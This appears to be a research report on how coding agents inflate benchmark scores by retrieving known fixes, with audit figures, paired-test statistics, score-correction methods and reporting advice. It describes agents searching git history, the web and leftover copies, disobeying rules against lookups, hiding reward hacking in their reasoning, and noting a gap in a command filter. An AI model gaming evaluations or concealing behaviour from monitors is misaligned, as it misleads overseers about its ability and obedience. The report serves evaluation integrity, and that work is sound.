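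The judges also found successful recall in 24.0% of the same model's offline runs, even though the projects had no merged solution for it to remember. The model may have recalled related code from later versions. Such recall probably helped little, because only about 32% of those runs passed, compared with about 43% of the others. The model may also have relied on memory when a task was hard. The three judges disagreed about success in a quarter of the runs in this setting, so the 24.0% is doubtful.

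The rule didn't consistently raise or lower pass rates on DeepSWE. With the rule, GLM-5.3-Flash's pass rate fell 5.6 points when the network was on and rose 0.9 points when it was off. Changes of this size could be random variation between runs.

### Harder tasks and more searches

Gui tested what agents do when the environment contains no answer. Nine models each made three attempts at 20 tasks from the Linux kernel, FFmpeg and LLVM, a set of tools for building compilers. The tasks came from a private collection and were not in the public benchmarks. Gui blocked the network, removed later commits and made the environment read-only, so the agents could study the code and propose a fix but not change or test anything.

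Nearly every model still looked for the answer, usually after its own analysis had stalled. In one run, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had to fix a timing error in a Linux network driver. It searched the disk for another copy of the driver and checked whether the repository its copy came from had later commits. It wrote that this was "a benchmark setup" in which the fix might still be present, and looked for commits that no branch pointed to. It then tried the kernel's website and the package cache before giving up and writing a plan from its own analysis.

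None of the models searched when the task was to correct an email address in a file header or add one line of file-type information. Models tended to search more on harder tasks. Gui measures difficulty by the standard deviation of a task's reward across repeated runs. Of the eight models other than Claude Opus 4.8, seven searched on a task with a standard deviation of 1.025, six on one at 0.845, three on one at 0.796 and two on one at 0.698.

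This is an imperfect measure of difficulty, since rewards vary only on tasks that a model can sometimes solve. A task that every run fails has no variation, so Gui's results don't show how often agents search on tasks far beyond their ability.

Some of the counted searches may also have been ordinary work. Listing the system's installed libraries or header files counts as a critical violation, but a programmer might do it to see what the code can use. On a video-encoding task, such a listing was the only reason GLM-5.3 was flagged. Gui excuses package queries in the FFmpeg build task but not in a Linux task about a package dependency, where they seem just as natural. The read-only setup may have encouraged searching, because an agent that can't compile or test has little else to do after reading the code.

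### Two different pictures of Claude Opus 4.8

Gui found no attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 to look up the answer, apart from the excused package queries, and concludes that recent Claude models no longer have the problem. But Jain reports that in 731 runs of the same model on SWE-Bench Pro, the auditor found that 63% of successful solutions used a retrieved fix. Opus 4.8 found the fix on the public web in 57% of all runs and in the git history in 9%.

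| | Gui | Jain |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Blocked | Open |
| Later commits | Removed | Still in the containers |
| Tasks | 20 private tasks from three large projects | 731 public SWE-Bench Pro tasks |
| What the agent could do | Read the code and propose a fix | Edit and run the code |
| Harness | Built by Gui | Cursor's standard harness |
| Reasoning effort | Not stated | Maximum |
| What counted | Attempts, excluding recall and routine history browsing | Retrieval of the known answer |

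Chance can't explain the difference. If Opus 4.8 searched on more than half of such tasks, it would almost never get through 19 of them without trying to search. But Gui's result covers only 19 tasks, so the true rate could still be as high as about 15%.

The closed network explains why Opus 4.8 couldn't find anything, but it doesn't explain why the model didn't try, since Gui counts failed attempts and other models made plenty of them. Differences in what auditors count also explain little. Gui would accept some of the history browsing that other auditors flag, but most of the cases in Jain's audit were web lookups, which Gui would count.

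The remaining possible explanations are the tasks, the harness and the effort setting. Opus 4.8 may search mainly when it has web access and the bug comes from a project whose fix is easy to look up. Effort may matter too. On SWE-bench Multilingual, closing the leaks lowered the model's score by 9.1 points at maximum effort and by 3.8 to 5.2 points at the three lowest settings. The instructions also make a difference, because Jain saw more attempts to look up the answer when the model was told to keep working without stopping.

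Some models may search little in Gui's setup. On the ten FFmpeg and LLVM tasks, Kimi K2.7 Code was also flagged only for package queries in the build task. Opus 4.6, an earlier Claude model, shows a similar contrast between setups. Closing the leaks lowered its scores by less than a point in Cursor's tests, but *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites a METR report that it tried to reward hack in about 80% of its attempts on an early version of a benchmark called MirrorCode. The comparison is loose because the model was trying to steal the grading rubric there, which is a different behaviour.

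Gui's conclusion about recent Claude models is therefore too broad. Cursor may already have the data to test it, because the company also ran Opus 4.8 with the history removed and the network restricted to package registries. It published only the scores from those runs. Counting the lookup attempts in the logs would show whether the model stops searching when the obvious sources are blocked.

### Whether training teaches the habit

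Gui's explanation, that models pick up the habit in leaky training environments, is reasonable, but Gui didn't test it. Testing it would require training the same model with and without the opportunity or reward for cheating.

Alibaba's Qwen Team ran a comparison of this kind in *The Verification Horizon* (2026). The team trained Qwen-Turbo on coding tasks, once with the test result as the main reward and once with a monitor that also penalised suspicious behaviour, such as opening the original pull request. The monitor later flagged 37.76% of the first version's runs and 1.31% of the second's, averaged over three SWE-bench benchmarks.

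The unmonitored version passed without a flag in 40.2% of runs, and the monitored version did so in 60.5%. The monitored version's total pass rate was lower, at about 61% compared with 69%, so someone looking only at that rate would have preferred the model that cheated more. One weakness is that the monitor's flags were also used to measure success. The model may have learned to avoid the behaviour the monitor recognised and used other shortcuts instead.

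The same study suggests why cleaning a training environment may not be enough. The team had already removed later commits and cut off the network for tasks that didn't need it. Agents searched the repository's history in 21% of the runs analysed, and passed slightly less often than average in those runs. But in the 4.3% of runs where they retrieved a solution from somewhere else, they passed 72% of the time, compared with 60% overall. Even a few successes like these can reinforce the habit of looking up solutions.

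Other developers saw similar behaviour during training. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* says Xiaomi saw it in uncleaned containers. In *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026), agents got the original source code through git, direct downloads, the package installer and Python's networking libraries. According to the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), agents in the later stages of training tried to reconnect their repositories to GitHub.

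Reinforcement learning also seems to increase exploitation more generally. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of models from before and after this kind of training. In every pair, the trained model exploited flaws in its tasks 32% to 170% more often. The tests involved behavior such as inventing a summary of a missing article or recording an invalid sale, so they provide little evidence about looking up fixes.

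Leaky training environments may not be the only cause of cheating. For *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), Xiaomi removed leaks from its environments, blocked the network and had a special agent search for remaining weaknesses. Xiaomi also trained the model on corrected examples of its own cheating. Confirmed cheating stayed below 2% of training runs. Yet Gui flagged MiMo-V2.6-Flash on four of the ten FFmpeg and LLVM tasks, including one where it tried to fetch the fix online and then searched the disk.

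Xiaomi's reward rule may be part of the reason. It withheld the reward only when a solution depended on a leaked answer, so a search that found nothing carried no specific penalty. Models may also have learned the habit from text written by programmers, who often look for existing fixes. In one of Xiaomi's examples, the agent wanted to check the project's changelog for "a more recent fix".

A habit learned in training can depend on the prompt, so the sharp drop in attempts under Ludwig and colleagues' rule is consistent with the training explanation. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), researchers trained two small models with an extra sentence in the prompt, and the models exploited a loophole almost every time. When the researchers removed the sentence for the test, the behaviour almost disappeared.

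Leaky training environments therefore probably strengthen the habit in some released models, though how much is unknown.

### Ability or obedience

When an agent has open network access and is told not to look up the answer, its score depends on both whether it can fix the bug and whether it follows the rule. Suppose two models each solve 70% of the tasks unaided and pass 90% when they look up the answer. If Model A breaks the rule in 5% of its runs and Model B in 50%, Model A would score about 71% and Model B about 80%, even though they are equally good at fixing the bugs unaided.

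| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Network closed | 70% | 70% |
| Network open, every pass counts | 71% | 80% |
| Network open, rule-breaking runs count as failures | 66.5% | 35% |

Models A and B are equally good at fixing bugs, and they get the same score when the network is closed. With the network open, Model B looks better if the evaluator counts every pass, because it cheats. If the evaluator instead fails every run that breaks the rule, Model B looks half as capable as Model A.

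Obedience is worth measuring, since a company may not want an agent that ignores its instructions. Evaluators should report how often the agent broke the rule separately from its pass rate with the leaks closed.

In Ludwig and colleagues' experiment, each model's pass rate on SWE-bench Multilingual differed by at most 2.2 points between the rule and the closed network. This is reassuring for anyone who has to leave the network open, but it applies only to models that follow the rule as closely as these three did.

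The attempt rate also measures different things with and without a rule. An agent that looks up a fix without a rule against it may be cheating by the evaluator's standards, but it isn't disobeying an instruction. GLM-5.3-Flash's 84.7% attempt rate without the rule shows its default behavior. Its 9.8% rate with the rule is closer to a measure of disobedience, though almost all of those attempts were recall, which may be hard for a model to avoid.

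### Why the rule still needs isolation

Prompts have worked less well in other experiments, most of which concern grader gaming. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) summarises results from ImpossibleBench, a benchmark whose tests conflict with the task description. Telling GPT-5 to stop and report such conflicts cut its cheating rate from 92% to 1% on simple tasks, but only from 66% to 54% on repository tasks. Letting the agent ask for human help cut the repository rate to 9%.

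In an experiment with eight models in the same paper, a simple instruction lowered reward hacking from 23.6% to 16.9% and raised costs by 16.6%. A written policy in the agent's workspace lowered it to 9.7%. When the policy also gave agents a way to report problems, reward hacking disappeared in six of the eight models.

Limiting what an agent can access can reduce shortcuts more than changing the wording of its prompt. In *hacktrace* (2026), a coding agent had to make a set of tests pass. When it could edit the test file, it took a shortcut in 16.3% of runs with the phrase "by any means necessary" in its prompt and 19.5% without it. When the tests were read-only and the prompt was similarly neutral, the rate was 0.9%. The editable and read-only versions used different problems, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

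A prohibition may also make cheating harder to see. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) describes training four models with prompts that ranged from requesting reward hacks to forbidding them. Forbidding them delayed and reduced the behaviour but didn't prevent it, and the models often hid or disguised it in their reasoning. If the same happens with lookups, an auditor who relies on the agent's reasoning will overestimate how well the rule works.

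A model can follow the wording of a rule and still find the answer somewhere the rule doesn't mention, as Opus 4.8 did with the leftover copy of Mako. A broader rule might have covered that copy, but deleting the copy would have worked whether or not the model obeyed.

Ludwig and colleagues say a prompt can't replace strict isolation. Blocking network access prevents the agent from downloading the answer even if it ignores the instruction, and an evaluator can test the block before the first run. To find out whether the agent followed an instruction, the evaluator has to audit its runs afterwards.

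Telling the agent not to look up the answer is still useful when the environment is closed. Failed attempts use up time and tokens, and an agent that keeps testing a closed network may find a gap that the evaluator missed.

During training, the Qwen3-Coder-Next team's harness blocked any command that contained both a repository link and a keyword such as `git`, `curl` or `wget`, and immediately told the agent what was prohibited. The team read trajectories and found that this effectively eliminated the cheating. As described, the filter would not catch an agent that installs a newer release with `pip`, because that command needs no repository link.

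Evaluators should remove any instruction to keep going no matter what. It also seems sensible to let the agent say that it couldn't solve the task. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that this option substantially reduced exploitation, although nobody in these studies tested it on looked-up fixes. Evaluators can run some tasks with and without the rule to see whether it stops the lookups and whether it also keeps the agent from legitimate work, such as reading old commits or installed libraries.

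## Measuring the inflation and correcting the score

An audit can show how many passes came from answers the agent found, but not how much lower the score would have been without those answers, because the agent might have solved some of those tasks unaided. To measure that, the evaluator has to rerun the tasks with access to the answers blocked.

### The paired test

A paired test runs the same system on the same tasks twice, once with the leaks open and once with them closed. The inflation is the first score minus the second. Everything else should stay the same between the two runs, including the model version, effort setting, harness, prompt and time limit.

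Shao and colleagues calculate inflation only when they have a defensible score without the leak, for example from a repaired task or a run without the source document. They never infer it from a judge's verdicts. In the five cases where they had scores with and without the leak, the leak added between 0.447 and 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. They had already confirmed a leak in each case, so these figures don't describe a typical benchmark.

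The closed score can be too low if the restrictions also block legitimate help, such as online documentation. One way to check is to include some tasks with no public solution in both runs. If the score on those tasks drops in the closed run by more than chance would explain, the restrictions themselves are lowering the agent's score.

The corrected score can also be too high, because the agent may still remember answers from training. Pang and colleagues tested models on BrowseComp questions without access to the web or local files. GPT-5.5 answered up to 28% of them, compared with an average of 1.5% for a group of small open-weight models. Some of those correct answers may come from general knowledge, but blocking leaked pages would not remove any that were memorized in training. The paired test therefore measures only runtime contamination.

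### Cursor's study

Jain combined an audit with a paired test. The audit covered 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 at maximum effort on SWE-Bench Pro. The model used a retrieved fix in 63% of the successful runs. Across all runs, it found the fix on the public web in 57% and in the git history in 9%.

Cursor then repeated the benchmark in its strict harness, which gives the agent a single-commit repository and access only to package registries. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%, the largest drop in the study. Opus 4.6's score fell by less than a point.

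Jain compared 18 combinations of model and effort setting on SWE-bench Multilingual. The table shows eight of them, with ranks among all 18 calculated from the published scores.

| Model and effort | Standard harness | Strict harness | Difference (points) | Rank, standard | Rank, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.16% | 82.03% | 9.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Opus 4.7 (max) | 84.80% | 80.47% | 4.3 | 3 | 3 |
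| Opus 4.8 (low) | 79.51% | 74.36% | 5.2 | 8 | 14 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.15% | 71.60% | 7.5 | 9 | 18 |
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 79.00% | 75.20% | 3.8 | 10 | 11 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 77.80% | 74.40% | 3.4 | 11 | 13 |
| Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.33% | 76.06% | 0.3 | 15 | 8 |
| GPT-5.5 (medium) | 75.30% | 74.20% | 1.1 | 18 | 15 |

The top three kept their places, but the order below them changed considerably. The rank correlation between the two lists is 0.76, where 1 would mean the same order. Repairing faulty tasks seems to disturb rankings less. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) describes fixes to 28 of Terminal-Bench 2.0's 89 tasks that raised scores by up to 12 points, yet the rank correlation across 19 agents was 0.958. This is probably because a faulty task lowers most agents' scores, while a leak helps only the agents that look for the answer.

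Some of the rank changes in Cursor's table are probably noise. In the strict harness, the 11 lowest-scoring combinations are within 4.5 points of each other, and Jain gives no margins of error.

Jain concludes that newer, more sophisticated models hack far more than older ones. That fits the Claude models in the study but, as Jain acknowledges, not the GPT models. GPT-5.5 had slightly smaller gaps than GPT-5.4 at the same effort settings.

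#### How far the figures carry over

Jain notes that the size of the gap depends on the setup, including the prompt. Cursor also used SWE-bench images from before SWE-bench removed the later commits, so an evaluator with newer images would start with one fewer leak.

Other teams' results confirm that the setup matters. Opus 4.6 lost less than a point on SWE-Bench Pro in Cursor's test, but almost seven points when Gupta and colleagues cleaned the containers. Subtracting 14.1 points from another evaluator's Opus 4.8 score would therefore be a mistake.

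Cursor also has a commercial interest in the result. It sells a coding tool, competes with the companies whose models it tested, and says it prefers benchmarks built from private code, like its own CursorBench. With the leaks closed, Composer 2.5 trails Opus 4.8 by 19 points on SWE-Bench Pro. On CursorBench, according to Cursor, it trails by only 0.6 points (63.2% to 63.8%) and costs $0.55 per task, compared with $7.59 for Opus. Outsiders can't check a private benchmark as they can a public one. But Cursor published the large drop in its own model's score, which makes it less likely that the company designed the study to flatter Composer.

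### Why the score fell less than the copying suggests

The 63% is a share of Opus 4.8's passes. The model passed 87.1% of the 731 tasks, so the 63% is equivalent to about 55% of all tasks, or roughly 401. If the model had been unable to solve any of those tasks itself, closing the leaks would have lowered its score by about 55 points. The score fell by only 14.1 points, or about 103 tasks.

The gap between 55 and 14.1 gives an estimate of how many of the copied tasks the model could do unaided. Let *R* be the share of all tasks that are retrieved solves, and *q* the share of those that the system would have solved anyway:

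inflation ≈ *R* × (1 − *q*)

With *R* at 54.9% and inflation at 14.1 points, *q* is about 74%, so the model could apparently have fixed about three out of four of these bugs without looking anything up. That is close to its 73.0% score on the whole benchmark in the strict harness, so the copied tasks were probably about as hard for it as the rest.

The formula assumes that results on the other tasks stay the same and that nothing leaks in the strict harness. If the agent got some fixes from newer packages on the open registries, the true *q* is lower than 74%.

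A separate experiment in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* gives a similar figure. A frontier model had copied solutions from GitHub for 351 tasks on the original SWE-Bench Pro. With GitHub blocked, it still solved 237 (68%) of them. The other 114 account for 15.6 percentage points on the 731-task benchmark.

The 68% may be slightly too low. A model that can solve a task four times out of five will fail one repeat in five by chance. Repeating only the tasks that passed counts these chance failures but misses tasks that would go from fail to pass. The comparison for SWE-Bench Pro Verified counted both, and found 186 passes lost and 15 gained, a net loss of 171.

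An evaluator who has an audit but no second run can use *R* as a rough upper limit on the inflation, provided the audit found nearly all the copying. For Opus 4.8, the audit alone would have put the inflation between zero and 55 points. An evaluator can't correct a score with a range that wide, but can tell from it that the score needs checking.

### Allowing for chance

Two runs of the same agent on the same tasks rarely give the same score. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran each combination of three models, two harnesses and two temperature settings ten times on SWE-bench Verified, producing 60,000 trajectories. The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the configuration.

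Setting the temperature to zero, which should make a model choose the same words each time, didn't remove the variation. In one pair of runs at zero, Qwen3-32B wrote the same first 93 tokens about a task in Django, a web framework. In one run it then looked in a single file and produced a broken patch, while in the other it searched the whole folder and solved the task.

The standard deviation between identical runs was typically 1.5 points. Bjarnason and colleagues use this to calculate how many runs an evaluator needs in each setting to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the 5% significance level.

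| True difference | Runs needed in each setting |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 1 |
| 5 points | 2 |
| 2 points | 9 |
| 1 point | 36 |

A 14.1-point drop is therefore visible in a single pair of runs. The 0.3-point drop for Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Multilingual could easily be chance, but with few runs, a real loss of a point or two could also produce it. These run counts come from models that solved at most about 64% of the tasks on a 500-task benchmark, so they are only a guide for stronger models or smaller benchmarks.

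#### A paired interval

Evaluators often compare two scores as if they came from unrelated sets of tasks. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends taking the difference on each question first and calculating the standard error from those differences. Questions that are hard in one run tend to be hard in the other, so their difficulty partly cancels out. If the two sets of scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, as in Miller's example, pairing halves the variance. (The paper puts the reduction at a third, but its own formula gives a half.)

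With one run per task in each setting, the calculation needs only three numbers. Let *n* be the number of tasks, *b* the number passed only with the leaks open, and *c* the number passed only with them closed. Then, to a close approximation:

inflation = (*b* − *c*) / *n*

standard error = √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² / *n*) / *n*

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. For SWE-Bench Pro Verified, *b* is 186 and *c* is 15. If the comparison covered all 731 public tasks, the inflation is 23.4 points, with an interval from 20.0 to 26.8.

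Tasks that the agent passed in both runs, or failed in both, don't affect the difference. McNemar's test, which checks whether the difference could be due to chance, therefore uses only *b* and *c*, the counts of tasks passed in just one run. The Python library described in *evalci* (2026) runs this test and gives an interval.

A single changed result is poor evidence that the agent needed the leak. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* compared GLM-5.3 in two harnesses, both without access to the fixes. The model solved 15 tasks only in the first harness and 21 only in the second. The net difference was 0.9 points, with an interval from −2.8 to +0.9, so 36 results changed without a clear difference in overall performance.

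Running each task several times narrows the interval. Miller warns against treating the repeated runs as separate tasks, so the evaluator should first average each task's results in each setting. Repeats are especially useful in a paired test, because much of the remaining uncertainty comes from variation between runs.

The intervals above are probably too narrow if results on tasks from the same project are correlated. SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks come from only 11 repositories, and an agent that finds one fix on a project's website may find the others there too. Miller gives a standard error formula for grouped questions, which tripled the standard error on a reading test with many questions about each passage.

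### Marking answers wrong or running them again

When an audit finds retrieved answers, the easiest correction is to mark them wrong. The alternative is to block the leak and let the agent try again. Anthropic used both methods in March 2026, after its improved detector found more leaked answers in its BrowseComp results.

For Opus 4.6 working as a team of several agents, the detector flagged 11 answers. Anthropic added the leaked pages to its blocklist and ran those questions again. Eight answers were still correct, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. For Sonnet 4.6 in the same arrangement, Anthropic also ran 11 flagged questions again, but only five answers were still correct. The score fell from 82.62% to 82.07%. (That drop corresponds to seven of the 1,266 questions, one more than the six lost answers explain.)

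For the single-agent scores, Anthropic marked the flagged answers wrong without rerunning the questions. This lowered Opus 4.6's score from 83.97% to 83.73% (three answers) and Sonnet 4.6's from 74.72% to 74.01% (nine answers). Anthropic checked only the best-scoring single-agent setup for each model.

The next table compares the two methods. The middle column is calculated from the published figures, and the last row refers to a complete second run, not a rerun of just the flagged tasks.

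| System and benchmark | Original score | Flagged answers marked wrong | Run again with leaks closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, several agents, BrowseComp | 86.81% | 85.94% | 86.57% |
| Sonnet 4.6, several agents, BrowseComp | 82.62% | 81.75% | 82.07% |
| Opus 4.8 (max), SWE-Bench Pro | 87.1% | 32.2% | 73.0% |

The choice of method hardly matters on BrowseComp, where the results differ by less than a point. On SWE-Bench Pro, marking every retrieved solve wrong would lower Opus 4.8's score from 87.1% to about 32%, less than half its score without access to the fixes. Marking retrieved answers wrong is a reasonable penalty for breaking a rule, but it gives a poor estimate of ability when copying is common.

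If the evaluator reruns only the flagged questions, any leak the detector missed still affects the score. The evaluator should repeat all flagged runs, including those that failed, because a leaked page can mislead an agent. Some medical sites did this by listing the answer options in a different order. Repeating only the flagged runs that passed would leave failures caused by leaks in the score. If many runs are flagged, it is simpler to run the whole benchmark again with the leaks closed.

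### Terminal-Bench's penalties

The organisers of a public leaderboard have to correct results that other people produced. Terminal-Bench 2.0's organisers tightened their rules after several incidents. They now require a trajectory for every passing trial (one attempt at one task), and an LLM judge reads all of them. A trial scores zero if the model found the solution online. If the submitter cheated, the organisers take down the whole submission and decide case by case whether the submitter's organisation may try again. Submitters can challenge a finding, and the organisers promised to publish the judge so that submitters can check their results before uploading them.

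The organisers have been fairly lenient with first offences. OpenBlock's agent OB-1 first ran with altered time limits, and the company said it hadn't known this was cheating. According to Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025), OpenBlock resubmitted with the correct limits and returned to first place. The organisers later removed OB-1 because of the encrypted solutions in its program, and OpenBlock apologised publicly. They also removed Pilot, an agent from QuantFlow that had uploaded each task's test folder during setup. QuantFlow called this an accident, and the organisers invited the company to resubmit.

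Automatic checks now catch some of these problems. Harbor, the software that runs Terminal-Bench, validates each submission before accepting it. According to Harbor's *Submit to a leaderboard*, typical requirements include at least five trials per task and no custom time limits or computing resources.

Harbor also hosts a set of 1,000 labelled trials for testing judges. The harness cheated in 469 of them, the model exploited the task in 373, 154 are clean, and the other four are refusals. With so few clean trials, the set is better for measuring how much cheating a judge misses than how often it wrongly flags a clean trial.

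#### The ForgeCode estimate

In March 2026, ForgeCode's agent led the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard with 81.8%. Stein and colleagues audited 364 of its trajectories with Meerkat and found answers in the agent's `AGENTS.md` instruction files. To estimate a fair score, they replaced the result of every trial that mentioned such a file with the result of the next-best submission that used the same model. The score fell to 71.7%, and ForgeCode dropped to 14th place.

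This estimate is uncertain. Five trials on each of the 89 tasks make 445 trials, and the 364 trajectories match the number of passes needed for a score of 81.8%. Lowering the score to 71.7% would remove about 45 passes. But Stein and colleagues found exact graded answers in the files for only two tasks, which account for at most ten passes. Marking all ten wrong would lower the score only to 79.6%.

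The remaining 35 or so passes come from trials that mention the file but contain no confirmed answer. In some, the agent may have used less obvious hints, and in others the file may have held only ordinary instructions. The substituted results also come from a different harness, which may be better or worse than ForgeCode's for reasons unrelated to cheating. Running ForgeCode again with an empty instruction file and no access to the solutions would have measured its uninflated score directly.

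The organisers chose a simpler remedy and gave zero to the trials in which they had found a downloaded solution. This suits a leaderboard because rerunning every disputed trial would cost the organisers money, and submitters who copied answers would risk nothing worse than a rerun. But the resulting score can be well below what the agent could do unaided.

### Keeping old and new scores apart

After a correction, readers need to know which older results they can still compare. Terminal-Bench 4.0 introduced a version number for this purpose. A change in the first digit means evaluators must run the agents again, because the tasks, prompts or environment have changed. A change in the second means they only need to grade the saved work again, and a change in the third leaves old results valid.

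Under this scheme, removing later commits from a container changes the first digit, because agents had access to the fix while they worked. Repairing a grader that agents could trick changes only the second digit. Version 4.0 also dropped two tasks because their solutions had become public.

The Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard gives a margin of error with each score. The top two entries are at 83.8% ± 1.2% and 83.1% ± 1.1%, which is too close to say which agent is better.

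### What to report with a score

Marie (2026) complains in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* that companies publish coding scores with very little information about the harness, prompts, tools and sampling, so readers can't tell whether two scores are comparable. The list below covers those details and the ones needed to judge leaks. An evaluator who can do only one run should block the leaks for that run and leave the inflation figure out of the report.

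- The exact model version, effort setting, sampling settings and harness version, with the full text of the prompt.
- The benchmark's version, the date of the container images, and any tasks left out, with the reason.
- What the agent could reach, including package registries and the model provider's own web search, and how much git history the container held. If the web was open, also the date of the test.
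- The rule on looking up answers, and whether the agent's instructions included it.
- The number of runs per task and a margin of error.
- The score with the leaks closed, as the main result. If there was also an open run, the paired difference with its interval, and the number of tasks that changed in each direction.
- For the audit, the number of runs examined, the judge's error rates on labelled runs, and how many of its verdicts people checked.
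- The rate of attempts and the rate of retrieved solves, both as shares of all runs. Cursor's 63%, 57% and 9% are easy to misread because the first is a share of successes only.
- How the evaluator treated flagged runs, with the score before and after the correction.
- Any test of memory, such as the score on search questions without tools.
- The logs, or a way to request them. For search agents, *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* recommends providing the search queries, the addresses of the pages retrieved and the intermediate evidence.
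- A dated list of later corrections, like the one at the front of Anthropic's system cards.
- Any financial interest in the result, including whether the evaluator sells one of the systems tested.
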